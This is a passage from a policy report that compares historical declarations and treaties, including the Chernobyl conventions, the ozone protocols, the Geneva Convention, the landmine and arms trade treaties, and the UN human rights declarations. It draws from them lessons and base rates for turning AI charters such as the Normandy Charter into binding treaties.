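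On 21 May 1986, less than four weeks after the Chernobyl explosion, the IAEA's board ordered the drafting of two conventions, one on notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. Experts from 62 states met on 21 July and finished both drafts by 15 August. A special conference adopted them on 26 September, and fifty states signed at once. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states and entered into force on 27 October. The assistance convention followed on 26 February 1987. Several governments promised to apply the conventions before they were legally bound, according to the IAEA's *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions* (1986).

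The negotiators worked so quickly partly because they could copy sentences from two existing sets of guidelines. A later IAEA volume on the negotiations prints both sets next to the working drafts.

| Subject | Guidelines, 1984–1985 | Draft conventions, August 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| **Which accidents count** | Releases that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | The same test in almost the same words |
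| **Warning** | A state *should* warn a neighbour if the emergency zone extends across the border | A state *must* warn the IAEA and all states that may be affected |
| **Content of the warning** | Facility, time, nature of the accident, release, weather, protective measures | Nearly the same list, with the assumed cause added |
| **Control of foreign helpers** | The state that asked for help has overall control; the helpers' leader runs the team | The same |
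| **Disputes** | Arbitration if either side requests it | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out |
| **Joint emergency planning** | A full chapter | Left out |

The treaty imposed stronger obligations than the guidelines and had a wider reach, but some of its content was weaker. Argentina complained that the chapter on planning had disappeared. Austria's expert said that turning the guidelines into conventions had taken considerable political will, and called the compromise "somewhat disappointing". His remarks are in the record of the final session in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986).

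Most delegations that spoke also wanted the duty to cover accidents with nuclear weapons. This was the most sensitive point, and the United States refused until the last day, citing national security. It then accepted an article under which states "may notify" other accidents, and the five nuclear powers made a non-binding pledge to do so.

An existing text can also limit what negotiators achieve. Italy wanted states to report any significant release, whether or not it crossed a border. Some experts replied that the mandate, like the guidelines, covered only accidents with effects across borders. Switzerland warned that countries would interpret "radiological safety significance" very differently, but the phrase stayed in. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source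 and no state ever reported an accident. The levels abroad were too low to endanger health, so arguably no state had a duty to report.

The will to act clearly came from the Chernobyl accident. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) describes the accident's influence on nuclear law as decisive, and Cameron (2009), in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, finds that all governments with nuclear power plants saw a common interest afterwards. Two comparisons help to separate the effect of the guidelines from that of the accident.

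In the first case, there was a text but no disaster. The IAEA issued recommendations on protecting nuclear material from theft in 1972. States turned them into a convention in 1979, but it entered into force only in February 1987, according to Watanabe. With the same agency and method, it took 15 years to get from the first text to entry into force, compared with just under two years for the notification convention and about three for the assistance convention.

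In the second case, states had no agreed draft when the disaster happened. Western European governments put their losses from Chernobyl in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and Austria wanted rules on states' liability as soon as possible. States managed only a 1988 protocol linking two older conventions on the liability of plant operators. This comparison is weaker because liability would have cost the Soviet Union a great deal of money, while a duty to warn costs very little.

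Chernobyl would probably have led to some treaty on early warning anyway, with the guidelines determining how soon it came and what it contained. Even so, this is the strongest case for writing a charter before governments are ready to act on it. After an AI disaster, leaders might want an agreement for a few weeks. Negotiators could then use a clause that defines a reportable incident, lists what a warning must contain and names who receives it. A general statement that humanity must keep control of AI would save them almost no work. The Global Compact report already recommends incident reporting, and a draft of the article would be a useful addition to it.

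Two advantages of 1986 would be harder to reproduce. Experts from the key states had written the guidelines, so their governments already knew the wording, and the IAEA had a board that could order negotiations within weeks. No comparable body exists for AI. A disaster could also make governments blame each other, or lead them to protect a programme they had come to see as decisive.

### Staging inside binding law: the ozone treaties

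Governments also acted in stages to protect the ozone layer, but their first step was already a treaty, the Vienna Convention, adopted on 22 March 1985. It commits states to do research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures", but it does not limit any chemical. Governments were still divided over controls on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans. They agreed to start talks on a protocol and aimed to adopt it in 1987.

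Two months later British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. On 16 September 1987 states adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and restricted trade with countries that did not join. It needed ratification by eleven states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989.

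The Vienna Convention does not show that a binding first stage works better than a declaration. It entered into force only in September 1988, a year after states had adopted the protocol, so its legal force cannot explain why the second stage came so quickly. The target date and the new evidence explain more, and governments can attach a target date to a non-binding declaration just as easily. Industry also helped, since DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced its support for international limits in 1986 and expected to sell substitutes, whereas developers of advanced AI have no obvious substitute to sell.

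The binding framework proved useful later because the parties met regularly, received scientific assessments and could vote to tighten the cuts on listed chemicals without a new round of ratifications. Regulators of a fast-changing technology need a similar process, which a declaration cannot provide.

In the table below, the first interval for ozone runs from the convention to the protocol. How quickly a treaty enters into force depends heavily on how many ratifications it requires, so quick entry into force is weak evidence of enthusiasm for the treaty.

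| Case | First text to treaty | Treaty to entry into force | Ratifications required | Support of leading states for the first text | Start of treaty talks | Shock in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Laws of war** | 25 years | 13 months | No minimum | Divided; some refused to be bound | Russian invitation, 1898–1899 | None |
| **Human rights** | 18 years | 9 years | 35 for each covenant | United States in favour; Soviet Union abstained | Mandate on the day of the declaration | None; decolonisation changed the majority |
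| **Outer space** | 3 years | 8 months | 5, including the Soviet Union, United Kingdom and United States | Both superpowers in favour | Rival drafts from both superpowers, 1966 | None; the Cuban crisis came before the declaration |
| **Torture** | 9 years | 2½ years | 20 | No state opposed | General Assembly mandate, 1977 | No single event |
| **Nuclear accidents** | 32 months (assistance); 20 months (notification) | 5 months; 1 month | 3 for each convention | Experts from both superpowers took part | IAEA board mandate, May 1986 | Chernobyl |
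| **Ozone layer** | 2½ years | 15 months | 11, with two-thirds of world consumption | In favour, but without limits on any chemical | Request for a protocol, 1985 | Discovery of the ozone hole |

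## Appeals and codes by private persons that led to treaties

Governments or their experts wrote the first text in every case from Brussels to Chernobyl. No government backs the Normandy Charter or the Rome Declaration, so treaties that began with private authors are closer precedents. Supporters of an AI agreement already cite them. For the launch of its compact report, Strategic Foresight Group asked what the world could learn from the Red Cross and the landmine ban. The speakers included Jody Williams, who shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the landmine campaign, and Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN).

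### The Red Cross, 1862 to 1864

Henry Dunant, a Geneva businessman, reached the Italian town of Castiglione on the evening of the battle of Solferino in June 1859 and spent several days nursing the wounded. The battle had wounded more than 30,000 men in ten hours, and the French army had more veterinary surgeons than doctors. In October 1862 Dunant published *A Memory of Solferino* at his own expense and sent it to monarchs, ministers and generals. The book ends by proposing that volunteers form relief societies in peacetime and that governments agree on a convention to protect the societies' work.

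*From Solferino to the Birth of Contemporary International Humanitarian Law* (Bugnion, 2009) describes how Gustave Moynier, a lawyer who chaired a local charity, had the charity discuss Dunant's ideas in February 1863. The charity appointed a committee of five that included both men. The committee invited Europe's governments to a conference and attached a draft of ten articles. The draft left out neutral status for doctors and the wounded, which apparently only Dunant thought achievable. He found support for the idea at a statistical congress in Berlin, then proposed it to the governments in a second circular, which he sent in the committee's name without his colleagues' agreement.

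Thirty-six people met in Geneva from 26 to 29 October 1863. Fourteen governments had sent eighteen of them to listen and report back. The conference adopted ten resolutions on relief societies, which private people could found at once without a treaty. It recommended neutrality to governments separately, because only a diplomatic conference could make it law. When Prussia and Austria invaded Denmark in February 1864, the new Prussian society helped the wounded. The committee sent two delegates and published their reports, apparently to convince governments that the plan was practical.

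The committee could not summon diplomats itself, so it wanted a great power to do it. It wrote to Napoleon III, but in May 1864 the French foreign ministry passed the task to Switzerland, for reasons that are unclear from the records. The Swiss government sent out invitations in June. Sixteen states met in August, and the first Geneva Convention was ready for signature on 22 August, 22 months after Dunant's book. The delegates made no major changes to the committee's draft, according to the introduction to *Geneva Convention, 1864* on lagen.nu. They did remove any mention of volunteers, because the French delegates said they had no authority to sign a convention that mentioned them. The delegates agreed instead to treat volunteers as part of the army medical services. The convention entered into force in June 1865. Austria, which had lost at Solferino, joined in 1866, and the United States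 did not ratify until 1882, according to The AFS Archive.

Every army had wounded men, so each gave up little by accepting the Dunant committee's proposal to spare the enemy's ambulances if the enemy did the same. The Swiss delegates reported that they had no opposing interests to reconcile. The idea was also older than the committee knew. A German doctor later found 291 earlier agreements on protecting the wounded and those who cared for them, nearly all from before 1800. In 1868 a second conference tried to extend the rules to war at sea, but its additional articles never entered into force.

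### The arms trade, 1993 to 2013

Limits on arms sales reduce exporters' income and influence, and a treaty took about twenty years. Amnesty International's *The long journey towards an Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) traces the idea to London in 1993 and 1994, when people from four campaign groups drafted a code for arms exports. European governments had already agreed on export criteria, but these were voluntary and the campaigners wanted binding ones. The Arms Control Association's *The Arms Trade Treaty At a Glance* reports that in October 1995 Óscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica and Nobel Peace laureate, asked his fellow laureates to promote an international agreement.

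The laureates launched their International Code of Conduct on Arms Transfers in New York on 29 May 1997. They included Amnesty, which won the prize in 1977. Speaking for Amnesty at the launch, Waltz (1997, *International Code of Conduct on Arms Transfers*) said it was urging members in over 100 countries to bring the code to their governments' attention.

The European Union adopted its own code in June 1998. It was voluntary, which disappointed the laureates, but its criteria were unusually detailed. In December 2008 the member states replaced it with a legally binding common position. This is a clear case of soft law becoming binding, but it took ten years even among governments that already made policy together. The common position still leaves each licensing decision to national authorities, and the EU's court generally has no jurisdiction over it.

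Progress at the United Nations was slower. Costa Rica circulated the laureates' code there in November 2000, and Amnesty's Brian Wood recalls that disarmament experts laughed at it. Friendly diplomats told the campaigners that the legal provisions needed more work. The campaigners went to international lawyers and in 2001 had a draft Framework Convention on International Arms Transfers, with some 200 references to existing standards. The laureates had wanted buyers to promote democracy, a condition many governments would never accept. The lawyers relied on obligations that states already had, so exporters would mainly have to avoid helping others break them. The Normandy Charter needs similar work. Its preamble lists human rights treaties, but its articles seldom refer to particular rules in them.

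A handful of governments supported the draft in 2001, and more than fifty did by early 2005. Britain's decision to support it in September 2004 probably mattered most, because Britain was a major exporter. France and the rest of the EU followed. In 2006 Britain, Costa Rica and five other states sponsored a General Assembly resolution that asked governments for their views on a treaty. It received 153 votes, with only the United States against. The negotiating mandate came in December 2009, after the Obama administration agreed to support talks if they proceeded by consensus.

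That condition nearly prevented the treaty. Talks in July 2012 ended without agreement, and in March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text. But Woolcott, the president of the conference, explains in *Arms Trade Treaty* that the mandate required him to report back to the Assembly, where a majority could adopt the text. The Assembly adopted it on 2 April 2013, by 154 votes to 3 with 23 abstentions. A mandate for AI talks could contain the same provision.

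The treaty, which entered into force in December 2014, bans a transfer if the exporting state knows that the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases the state must assess the danger and refuse the export if there is an "overriding risk" of harm. "Overriding" is as vague as "extreme", and the exporting state itself judges the risk. Russia and India have not joined. China joined in 2020, while the United States signed in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

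Amnesty naturally gives the campaigners most of the credit. Woolcott, an Australian diplomat, also describes exporting states that wanted their competitors to face the same rules. The campaigners supplied the text and the pressure, but the exporters' commercial interest probably helped the campaign succeed.

### Landmines, 1992 to 1997

Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Governments first addressed landmines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. In May 1996 they agreed to tighten the treaty's restrictions on landmines but did not ban them.

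Canada then invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa, where fifty of them declared in October 1996 that they would work for a ban. Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, closed the meeting by inviting them back to sign a treaty by the end of 1997, which he had not warned most of them he would do. Austria supplied the draft, and states negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) points out that the new forum allowed a two-thirds vote when consensus failed. The United States wanted exceptions, including one for Korea, and stayed out when the others refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

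The last stage, from declaration to signature, took 14 months. The declaration had no more legal force than the Rome Declaration, but it came from governments, which could conclude treaties, and one of them had set a date and offered to host the signing. The Global Call for AI Red Lines also sets a date, but campaigners chose that date and no government has adopted it.

### Nuclear weapons, 2014 to 2017

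In 1997 lawyers, scientists and doctors opposed to nuclear weapons published a model convention with detailed rules on verification, and Costa Rica circulated it at the United Nations. The nuclear powers took no interest. Campaigners later followed the example of the landmine campaign and focused on the harm nuclear weapons do to people. Three intergovernmental conferences addressed that harm in 2013 and 2014.

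At the last of these, in Vienna in December 2014, Austria pledged to work to "fill the legal gap" on prohibiting and eliminating nuclear weapons. It invited other states to join, and ICAN recruited governments for what became the Humanitarian Pledge, which 127 states had endorsed by the end of 2015. A year later the General Assembly voted for negotiations, and on 7 July 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons with 122 votes. The process was quick because supporters could outvote opponents and the nuclear powers did not attend. Endorsing the pledge was much easier than ratifying the treaty, which has 75 parties twelve years after the pledge.

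| | Red Cross | Arms trade | Landmines | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private contribution** | Dunant's book; the committee's draft convention | Draft code, 1993–1994; laureates' code, 1997; lawyers' draft, 2001 | Campaign for a total ban | Model convention, 1997; campaign for the pledge |
| **Main sponsoring states** | Switzerland | Costa Rica, then Britain and five others as well | Canada and Austria | Austria |
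| **Forum** | Diplomatic conference in Geneva | UN conference by consensus, then an Assembly vote | Conferences outside the United Nations, with voting | UN conference, with voting |
| **Time to an agreed treaty** | 22 months from the book | About 20 years from the first draft; 16 from the laureates' code | 5 years from the start of the campaign; 11 months from the Ottawa declaration | 31 months from the pledge |
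| **Major powers outside** | Austria until 1866, Russia until 1867, United States until 1882 | United States, Russia, India | United States, Russia, China, India | All nine nuclear-armed states |

### Effects on members and outsiders

The mine ban has worked best among the countries that joined it. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which presents the campaign's annual Landmine Monitor, the treaty binds 162 countries. Ninety-four have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines, and 32 have cleared all known minefields since 1999. Destroying mines and clearing land cost money, and the treaty sets deadlines for both, so it is unlikely that all this would have happened without it.

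Casualty figures are harder to interpret. The Monitor recorded about 9,000 casualties in 1999, fewer than 4,000 in 2013 and 6,929 in 2025. Half of those in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which is a party to the treaty. The Syrian figure rose largely because refugees were returning to contaminated land. The totals also include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, which the treaty does not ban. They depend on where wars are fought and where people flee, so they are a poor measure of how well the parties comply.

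Critics call treaties without the great powers utopian, and even counter-productive, because those powers have the military and economic means to make cooperation work. Adam Bower, a political scientist, replies that the mine ban and the International Criminal Court have had substantial effects anyway. He argues that states outside a treaty have to respond to the expectations it creates, and that some have partly adapted to the mine ban. According to a review of his book in E-International Relations, he also acknowledges that other non-parties look for alternative legal arrangements to avoid the ban.

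Until a few years ago the evidence favoured Bower. Human Rights Watch's *Preventing Suffering Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2017) reported that most of the three dozen countries outside the treaty were observing it. The lawyer Stuart Casey-Maslen noted that China and the United States had cleared most or all of the mines on their own territory. But this was weak evidence for Bower's view, because armies that expect no invasion have little use for mines at home.

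Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 severely tested the treaty. Russia, a non-party, laid mines on a huge scale. The United States sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and the Trump administration reversed American limits on their use in 2025, as Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving the treaty on 27 June 2025, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months after notice.

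Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). That is more than a quarter of the number that all the treaty's parties have destroyed. Ukraine could not lawfully withdraw during a war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow either. It has since produced and used mines.

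The five states withdrew from a treaty with more than 160 members, and Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. The five governments cited the threat to their security, and Ukraine offered a legal argument. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, under which governments that feel bound by a norm explain their departures from it, the norm survives. It protects many civilians even if states abandon it when they expect to be invaded. A ban on a dangerous military use of AI would be worth much less if states treated it the same way, since governments would most want to break it in an emergency.

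Any effect of the arms trade rules on the volume or destination of weapons is difficult to show. Russian exports have fallen steeply, for instance, but Russia never joined the treaty. The rules have sometimes affected procedure. In 2019 the English Court of Appeal held that Britain had unlawfully licensed arms for Saudi Arabia, because ministers had not assessed whether earlier air strikes in Yemen broke humanitarian law. The court applied a British criterion that matched one in the EU's binding text of 2008. Ministers made the assessment and resumed licensing the following year.

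The nuclear ban has not eliminated any warheads. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that more than 12,000 remain and that the total is likely to grow. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. Parke nevertheless claimed some influence on them, in Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had widened its compensation law for test victims. The timing is weak evidence that the treaty led to these measures, and neither of them limits nuclear weapons.

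The treaty also shows that counting signatures can mislead. Its 75 parties make up 39 per cent of the UN's members, more than the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm could reach its tipping point, but they include no state whose participation is critical.

At the conference, the parties called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. This gave the AI appeals government backing they had lacked, since the demand is close to the Rome Declaration's, but none of these governments has nuclear weapons.

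### How far the precedents fit AI

Dunant could describe men dying on a church floor, and the landmine campaign could bring survivors to conferences. The gravest harms that the AI charters warn of have not happened, so their supporters have no such victims to point to. Founding Fuel's *Why AI needs a new safety architecture* observes that most regulation learns from failure, and asks what happens if some failures allow no second chance.

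The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a precedent for prohibiting a weapon before armies introduce it on the battlefield. States adopted the ban by consensus within the CCW. Rosert and Sauer explain that diplomats in the 1970s had discussed the lasers under the broad heading of "future weapons", which made them seem less urgent than napalm. A ban became possible once Sweden and Switzerland treated them as a separate problem. The Red Cross then worked mainly by giving governments expert advice, with little public shaming. It also helped that everyone could imagine going blind, even though the technology was new, and that armies could keep their lasers for finding ranges and guiding munitions.

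An AI charter could follow this example by naming a particular act and a harm that people already understand, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen. "Systems that escape human control" is more abstract, closer to "future weapons". Rosert and Sauer similarly object that the campaign against autonomous weapons borrowed its arguments from the landmine campaign, even though autonomous weapons are more abstract than landmines.

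How much a state loses by giving something up also matters. Armies could do without antipersonnel mines because they had artillery, antivehicle mines and, in most cases, no enemy at the border. Keeping a human in the decision to launch nuclear weapons likewise requires a state to give up little. A government that gave up the most capable AI models would have no equivalent substitute, and it might fear falling behind economically as well as militarily.

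The landmine treaty also worked without the great powers because a country that clears its own mines protects its own farmers, whatever Russia does. Loss of control over AI is more like nuclear war, because restraint by countries without the technology does little to prevent it. But Strategic Foresight Group sees leverage in countries that import AI. The parties to the nuclear ban had no such leverage because they weren't customers for warheads, whereas AI companies want customers in countries such as Brazil, at least for their commercial products.

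The small number of developers could even be an advantage, since a treaty that bound a few states would cover most of the danger. But private campaigns have been good at winning majorities of states, which are of limited use if they don't include those few. In the arms trade, one large exporter's change of mind brought in others that years of support from Costa Rica had not. An AI charter would similarly benefit from a sponsor state with advanced developers. France hosts Mistral, one of Europe's leading AI companies, and would be easy for the drafters to approach because its foreign ministry's college took part in the Normandy masterclass.

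## Declarations that did not lead to treaties, and what the counts show

France has already taken a privately written draft, the Global Pact for the Environment, to the United Nations, but it did not lead to a treaty. Many other charters and declarations have not led to treaties either.

### Environmental charters and pacts

A Paris legal think tank brought together about a hundred lawyers, chaired by Laurent Fabius, a former prime minister, who finished the draft pact in 2017. Its 26 articles would have turned principles that most governments already said they accepted, such as making polluters pay, into general legal duties. President Macron presented the draft in New York that September. In May 2018 the General Assembly voted by 143 to 5, with 7 abstentions, to set up a working group. The United States and Russia voted against.

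In the vote, governments agreed only to discuss gaps in environmental law and whether a new instrument was feasible, not to negotiate one. At three meetings in Nairobi in 2019, some governments saw no gap that needed a treaty, and others feared that a general text would unsettle the compromises in existing treaties on particular subjects. The group recommended a political declaration instead, which states adopted in March 2022. The pact therefore failed at the third of the six steps, although it had a finished legal text and the support of a large majority, including a permanent member of the Security Council.

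The Earth Charter got less far. Governments could not agree on such a charter for the 1992 Rio conference. Maurice Strong, who had run the conference, and Mikhail Gorbachev then revived the idea as a private initiative, and a commission of prominent people launched the text in The Hague in June 2000. The Earth Charter ends by calling for a legally binding instrument on environment and development to carry out its principles.

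Lawyers at the International Union for Conservation of Nature had already drafted such a treaty, the Draft International Covenant on Environment and Development. They presented it in 1995 and had published five editions by 2015, but governments never negotiated it. Thousands of organisations endorsed the Earth Charter, but negotiators at the 2002 Johannesburg summit deleted a reference to it from the political declaration. UNESCO's member states recognised the charter as an important ethical framework in 2003, but it stalled at the second step, even though a treaty text was ready for the fourth. After Chernobyl, having a text ready saved months because the IAEA's board had ordered a treaty, whereas there has been no such order for the draft covenant in more than thirty years.

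Governments themselves wrote the declaration on forests. The leading industrial countries called for a forest convention in 1990. Malaysia and India led the resistance, since many developing countries saw the proposal as an attempt by states that had cleared their own forests long ago to control other countries' resources. At Rio, governments settled for principles whose official title begins "Non-legally binding". They opened conventions on climate and biodiversity for signature at the same conference, so they were not against environmental treaties in general. UN talks on forests went on for years and produced another non-binding instrument in 2007. European governments decided in 2011 to negotiate a regional forest treaty, but they could not agree on the text.

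Negotiations on a forest treaty and on the Global Pact both failed to produce a treaty before states settled for declarations, so neither case supports the argument that declarations take the place of treaties.

### Cloning, detention and cyberspace

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a convention against reproductive cloning, the creation of a cloned baby, and the General Assembly set up a committee to consider it. Hardly any government defended reproductive cloning, but Costa Rica, the United States and others wanted to ban all human cloning, including the cloning of embryos for medical research, which Britain and Belgium wanted to allow. Neither side would accept a treaty on the other's terms, and in November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the subject.

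A year later governments gave up on a treaty, and in March 2005 the Assembly instead adopted a declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", which each side could interpret in its own way. Of the treaty's two original sponsors, Germany voted for the declaration and France voted against it.

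The Normandy Charter's scope could lead to a similar failure. If its supporters insist on putting all its bans in one treaty, a dispute over what counts as systemic harm to societies could also block the ban on systems that escape human control.

A proposal can still fail after it is made non-binding. *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making* (Kravik, 2021) describes an attempt to improve the rules on detention in civil wars. The Red Cross found that most governments saw serious gaps in the law. In 2011 states asked it to propose solutions, and it and the Swiss government consulted them from 2012 to 2015. Russia, Iran, Israel, the United States, India and Pakistan firmly opposed new binding law. States then asked for an outcome "of a non-legally binding nature", but in December 2018 they could not agree on that either.

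In cyberspace, governments did agree on a non-binding text. In 2015, experts from twenty states, including the United States, Russia and China, settled on eleven norms, one of which was that states should not deliberately damage another country's critical infrastructure. The General Assembly endorsed their report that December. The same month, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

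The norms have not led to a treaty because the major powers disagree about whether to have one. When a UN working group met in 2019, Russia called for a convention, with support from Iran and Syria. Western governments preferred to clarify the existing rules, Kravik reports. They suspected that new treaties on cyberspace would give governments more control over the internet and more room for censorship. The UN talks ended in July 2025 with a plan for a permanent forum. Western governments preferred non-binding norms as the final result, while Russia treated them as a first stage. Signatories to an AI charter could be divided in the same way without anyone noticing until treaty talks began.

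Russia had more success with a convention on cybercrime, which did not grow out of the eleven norms. In 2019 the Assembly voted by 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start drafting it. The Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024, and more than sixty states signed it in Hanoi the following October. Kravik had thought it highly unlikely that the process would attract many states beyond those that had voted for it. A narrow majority was enough to start negotiations, and some opponents then chose to help shape the text.

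### The right to peace

Of the efforts that did not lead to a treaty, the campaign for a human right to peace is the closest in subject to the Normandy Charter. On 10 December 2010, a congress of civil society groups in Santiago de Compostela, Spain, adopted the Santiago Declaration. The declaration understands peace in the positive sense and derives many specific rights from it, including rights to disarmament and to conscientious objection. A committee of experts advising the UN Human Rights Council used much of this in its own 2012 draft.

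Governments then negotiated for three years and removed nearly all of it. The Declaration on the Right to Peace, which the General Assembly adopted on 19 December 2016, has five short articles. The first provides that everyone has the right "to enjoy peace" in conditions where human rights are protected and development is fully realised. The declaration creates no specific duty to disarm and contains no plan for a treaty.

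The vote was 131 to 34, with 19 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and most other Western states voted against, largely because they denied that international law contains such a right. The campaigners had given up the specific clauses without winning over their opponents. The Assembly voted on a text that dropped most of what the campaigners had asked for, so the Santiago text did not really pass the second step.

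### Looking back and looking forward

Many treaties were preceded by a declaration, but a person drafting a charter needs to know what share of declarations later led to a treaty. That share can be much lower than the share of treaties that followed a declaration, because declarations are easy to adopt and governments adopt many that lead to nothing further. Estimating it from treaties alone is a selection error, since it leaves out the declarations that failed.

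Both can be calculated from the General Assembly's declarations on human rights. The table lists 28 declarations, adopted from 1948 to 2018, that mainly concern the rights or protection of people. A worldwide UN human rights treaty counts if it is devoted to the same subject as the declaration and the Assembly adopted it later.

| Year | Subject of the declaration | Treaty on the same subject | Years between |
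|---|---|---|---|
| **1948** | Human rights in general | Two covenants, 1966 | 18 |
| **1959** | Children | Convention, 1989 | 30 |
| **1960** | Independence of colonies | None | – |
| **1963** | Racial discrimination | Convention, 1965 | 2 |
| **1967** | Discrimination against women | Convention, 1979 | 12 |
| **1967** | Territorial asylum | None; a conference failed in 1977 | – |
| **1969** | Social progress and development | None | – |
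| **1971** | People with intellectual disabilities | Convention on disability, 2006 | 35 |
| **1974** | Women and children in armed conflict | None; a protocol of 2000 covers child soldiers | – |
| **1975** | Uses of science and technology | None | – |
| **1975** | Disabled people | Convention on disability, 2006 | 31 |
| **1975** | Torture | Convention, 1984 | 9 |
| **1977** | Apartheid in sports | Convention, 1985 | 8 |
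| **1981** | Religious intolerance | None | – |
| **1984** | Right of peoples to peace | None | – |
| **1985** | Victims of crime and abuse of power | None | – |
| **1985** | Foreign residents | None; a convention of 1990 covers migrant workers | – |
| **1986** | Foster care and adoption | None from the UN; a Hague convention of 1993 covers adoption abroad | – |
| **1986** | Right to development | None; a draft covenant went to the Assembly in 2023 | – |
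| **1992** | Enforced disappearance | Convention, 2006 | 14 |
| **1992** | Minorities | None | – |
| **1993** | Violence against women | None worldwide; regional treaties only | – |
| **1998** | Human rights defenders | None | – |
| **2005** | Human cloning | None | – |
| **2007** | Indigenous peoples | None | – |
| **2011** | Human rights education | None | – |
| **2016** | Right to peace | None | – |
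| **2018** | Peasants | None | – |

A treaty followed nine of the 28 declarations, or 32 per cent, and the median interval was 14 years. Looking back from the treaties gives a much more encouraging result. The human rights chapter of the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General* (2026) contains 13 worldwide treaties, leaving aside protocols and one regional fund. A declaration on the same subject came before nine of the 13, or 69 per cent. (Both counts arrive at nine by coincidence. One declaration led to two covenants, while two declarations on disability share one convention.)

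The share depends somewhat on the definitions. It rises to 43 per cent if the treaties on migrant workers, adoption and child soldiers also count. It falls to 25 per cent without the two declarations on disability. The convention of 2006 followed these only after more than thirty years and a change in how governments thought about disability. The share would fall to 28 per cent if the table included four declarations that mainly promote peaceful attitudes or women's part in keeping the peace, none of which led to a treaty. The median stays between 12 and 14 years under any of these definitions.

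Eight of the 13 declarations from before 1980 led to a treaty, compared with one of the 15 since. Part of the difference is that older declarations have had more time. But a gap remains if only treaties adopted within 15 years of the declaration count, with four of 13 before 1980 and one of 12 between 1981 and 2007. The numbers are too small to prove a decline, although they fit the general slowdown in treaty-making.

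A declaration is less likely to lead to a treaty when some states vote against it. The declarations on development, cloning, indigenous peoples, peace and peasants all drew votes against, and none has led to a treaty. Unanimous adoption does not guarantee a treaty either. The Assembly adopted the asylum declaration unanimously in 1967 and later convened a conference to turn it into a convention, but delegates met in Geneva for four weeks in early 1977 and got through only a few articles. Governments that had endorsed asylum as a principle were not ready for a legal duty that would limit their control over who could stay.

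In December 1962 the Assembly asked for two declarations, one on racial discrimination and one on religious intolerance, each to be followed by a convention. The declaration on race took less than a year and its convention two more. The declaration on religion took until 1981, and no convention followed. The comparison is unusually good because both subjects began with the same plan at the same time, so the plan cannot explain the difference. The newly independent states of Africa and Asia badly wanted binding rules on race, whereas governments disagreed about religion, even on matters as basic as the right to change one's faith.

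These figures are best read as an upper limit for an AI charter. They cover only texts that the General Assembly had already adopted, and it has not adopted the Normandy Charter. If the Charter had an even chance of becoming an Assembly declaration, and then the average chance of leading to a treaty, the combined chance would be about one in six. The share also counts treaties that followed a declaration whether or not the declaration helped bring them about. Human rights treaties are relatively easy for governments to adopt, because a state that stops torturing prisoners does not fall behind a rival that continues. Adoption is also only the fourth step, and states do not always ratify the treaties that are adopted. The United States has ratified three of the nine that followed a declaration.

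### Fewer treaties and more non-binding agreements

New multilateral treaties of all kinds have become rarer. In *When Structures Become Shackles*, Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014) counted between 34 and 37 new multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General in every decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, but only 20 in the 2000s. They found a similar decline in the broader UN treaty series, from 406 multilateral entries in the 1990s to 262 in the 2000s.

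Pauwelyn's count also included no new treaties from 2011 to 2013, partly because of when it was made. The current United Nations list contains four from 2012 and 2013, including the Arms Trade Treaty. Even so, the decline has continued. Counting every separately numbered entry on the list gives 42 treaties from the 1990s, 26 from the 2000s, 14 from the 2010s and 5 from the start of 2020 to the end of April 2026. These figures are slightly higher than Pauwelyn's method would give. At the current rate, this decade would end with about eight. Three of the five concern commercial matters, such as the sale of ships by court order, and the most recent disarmament treaty on the list is the 2017 nuclear ban.

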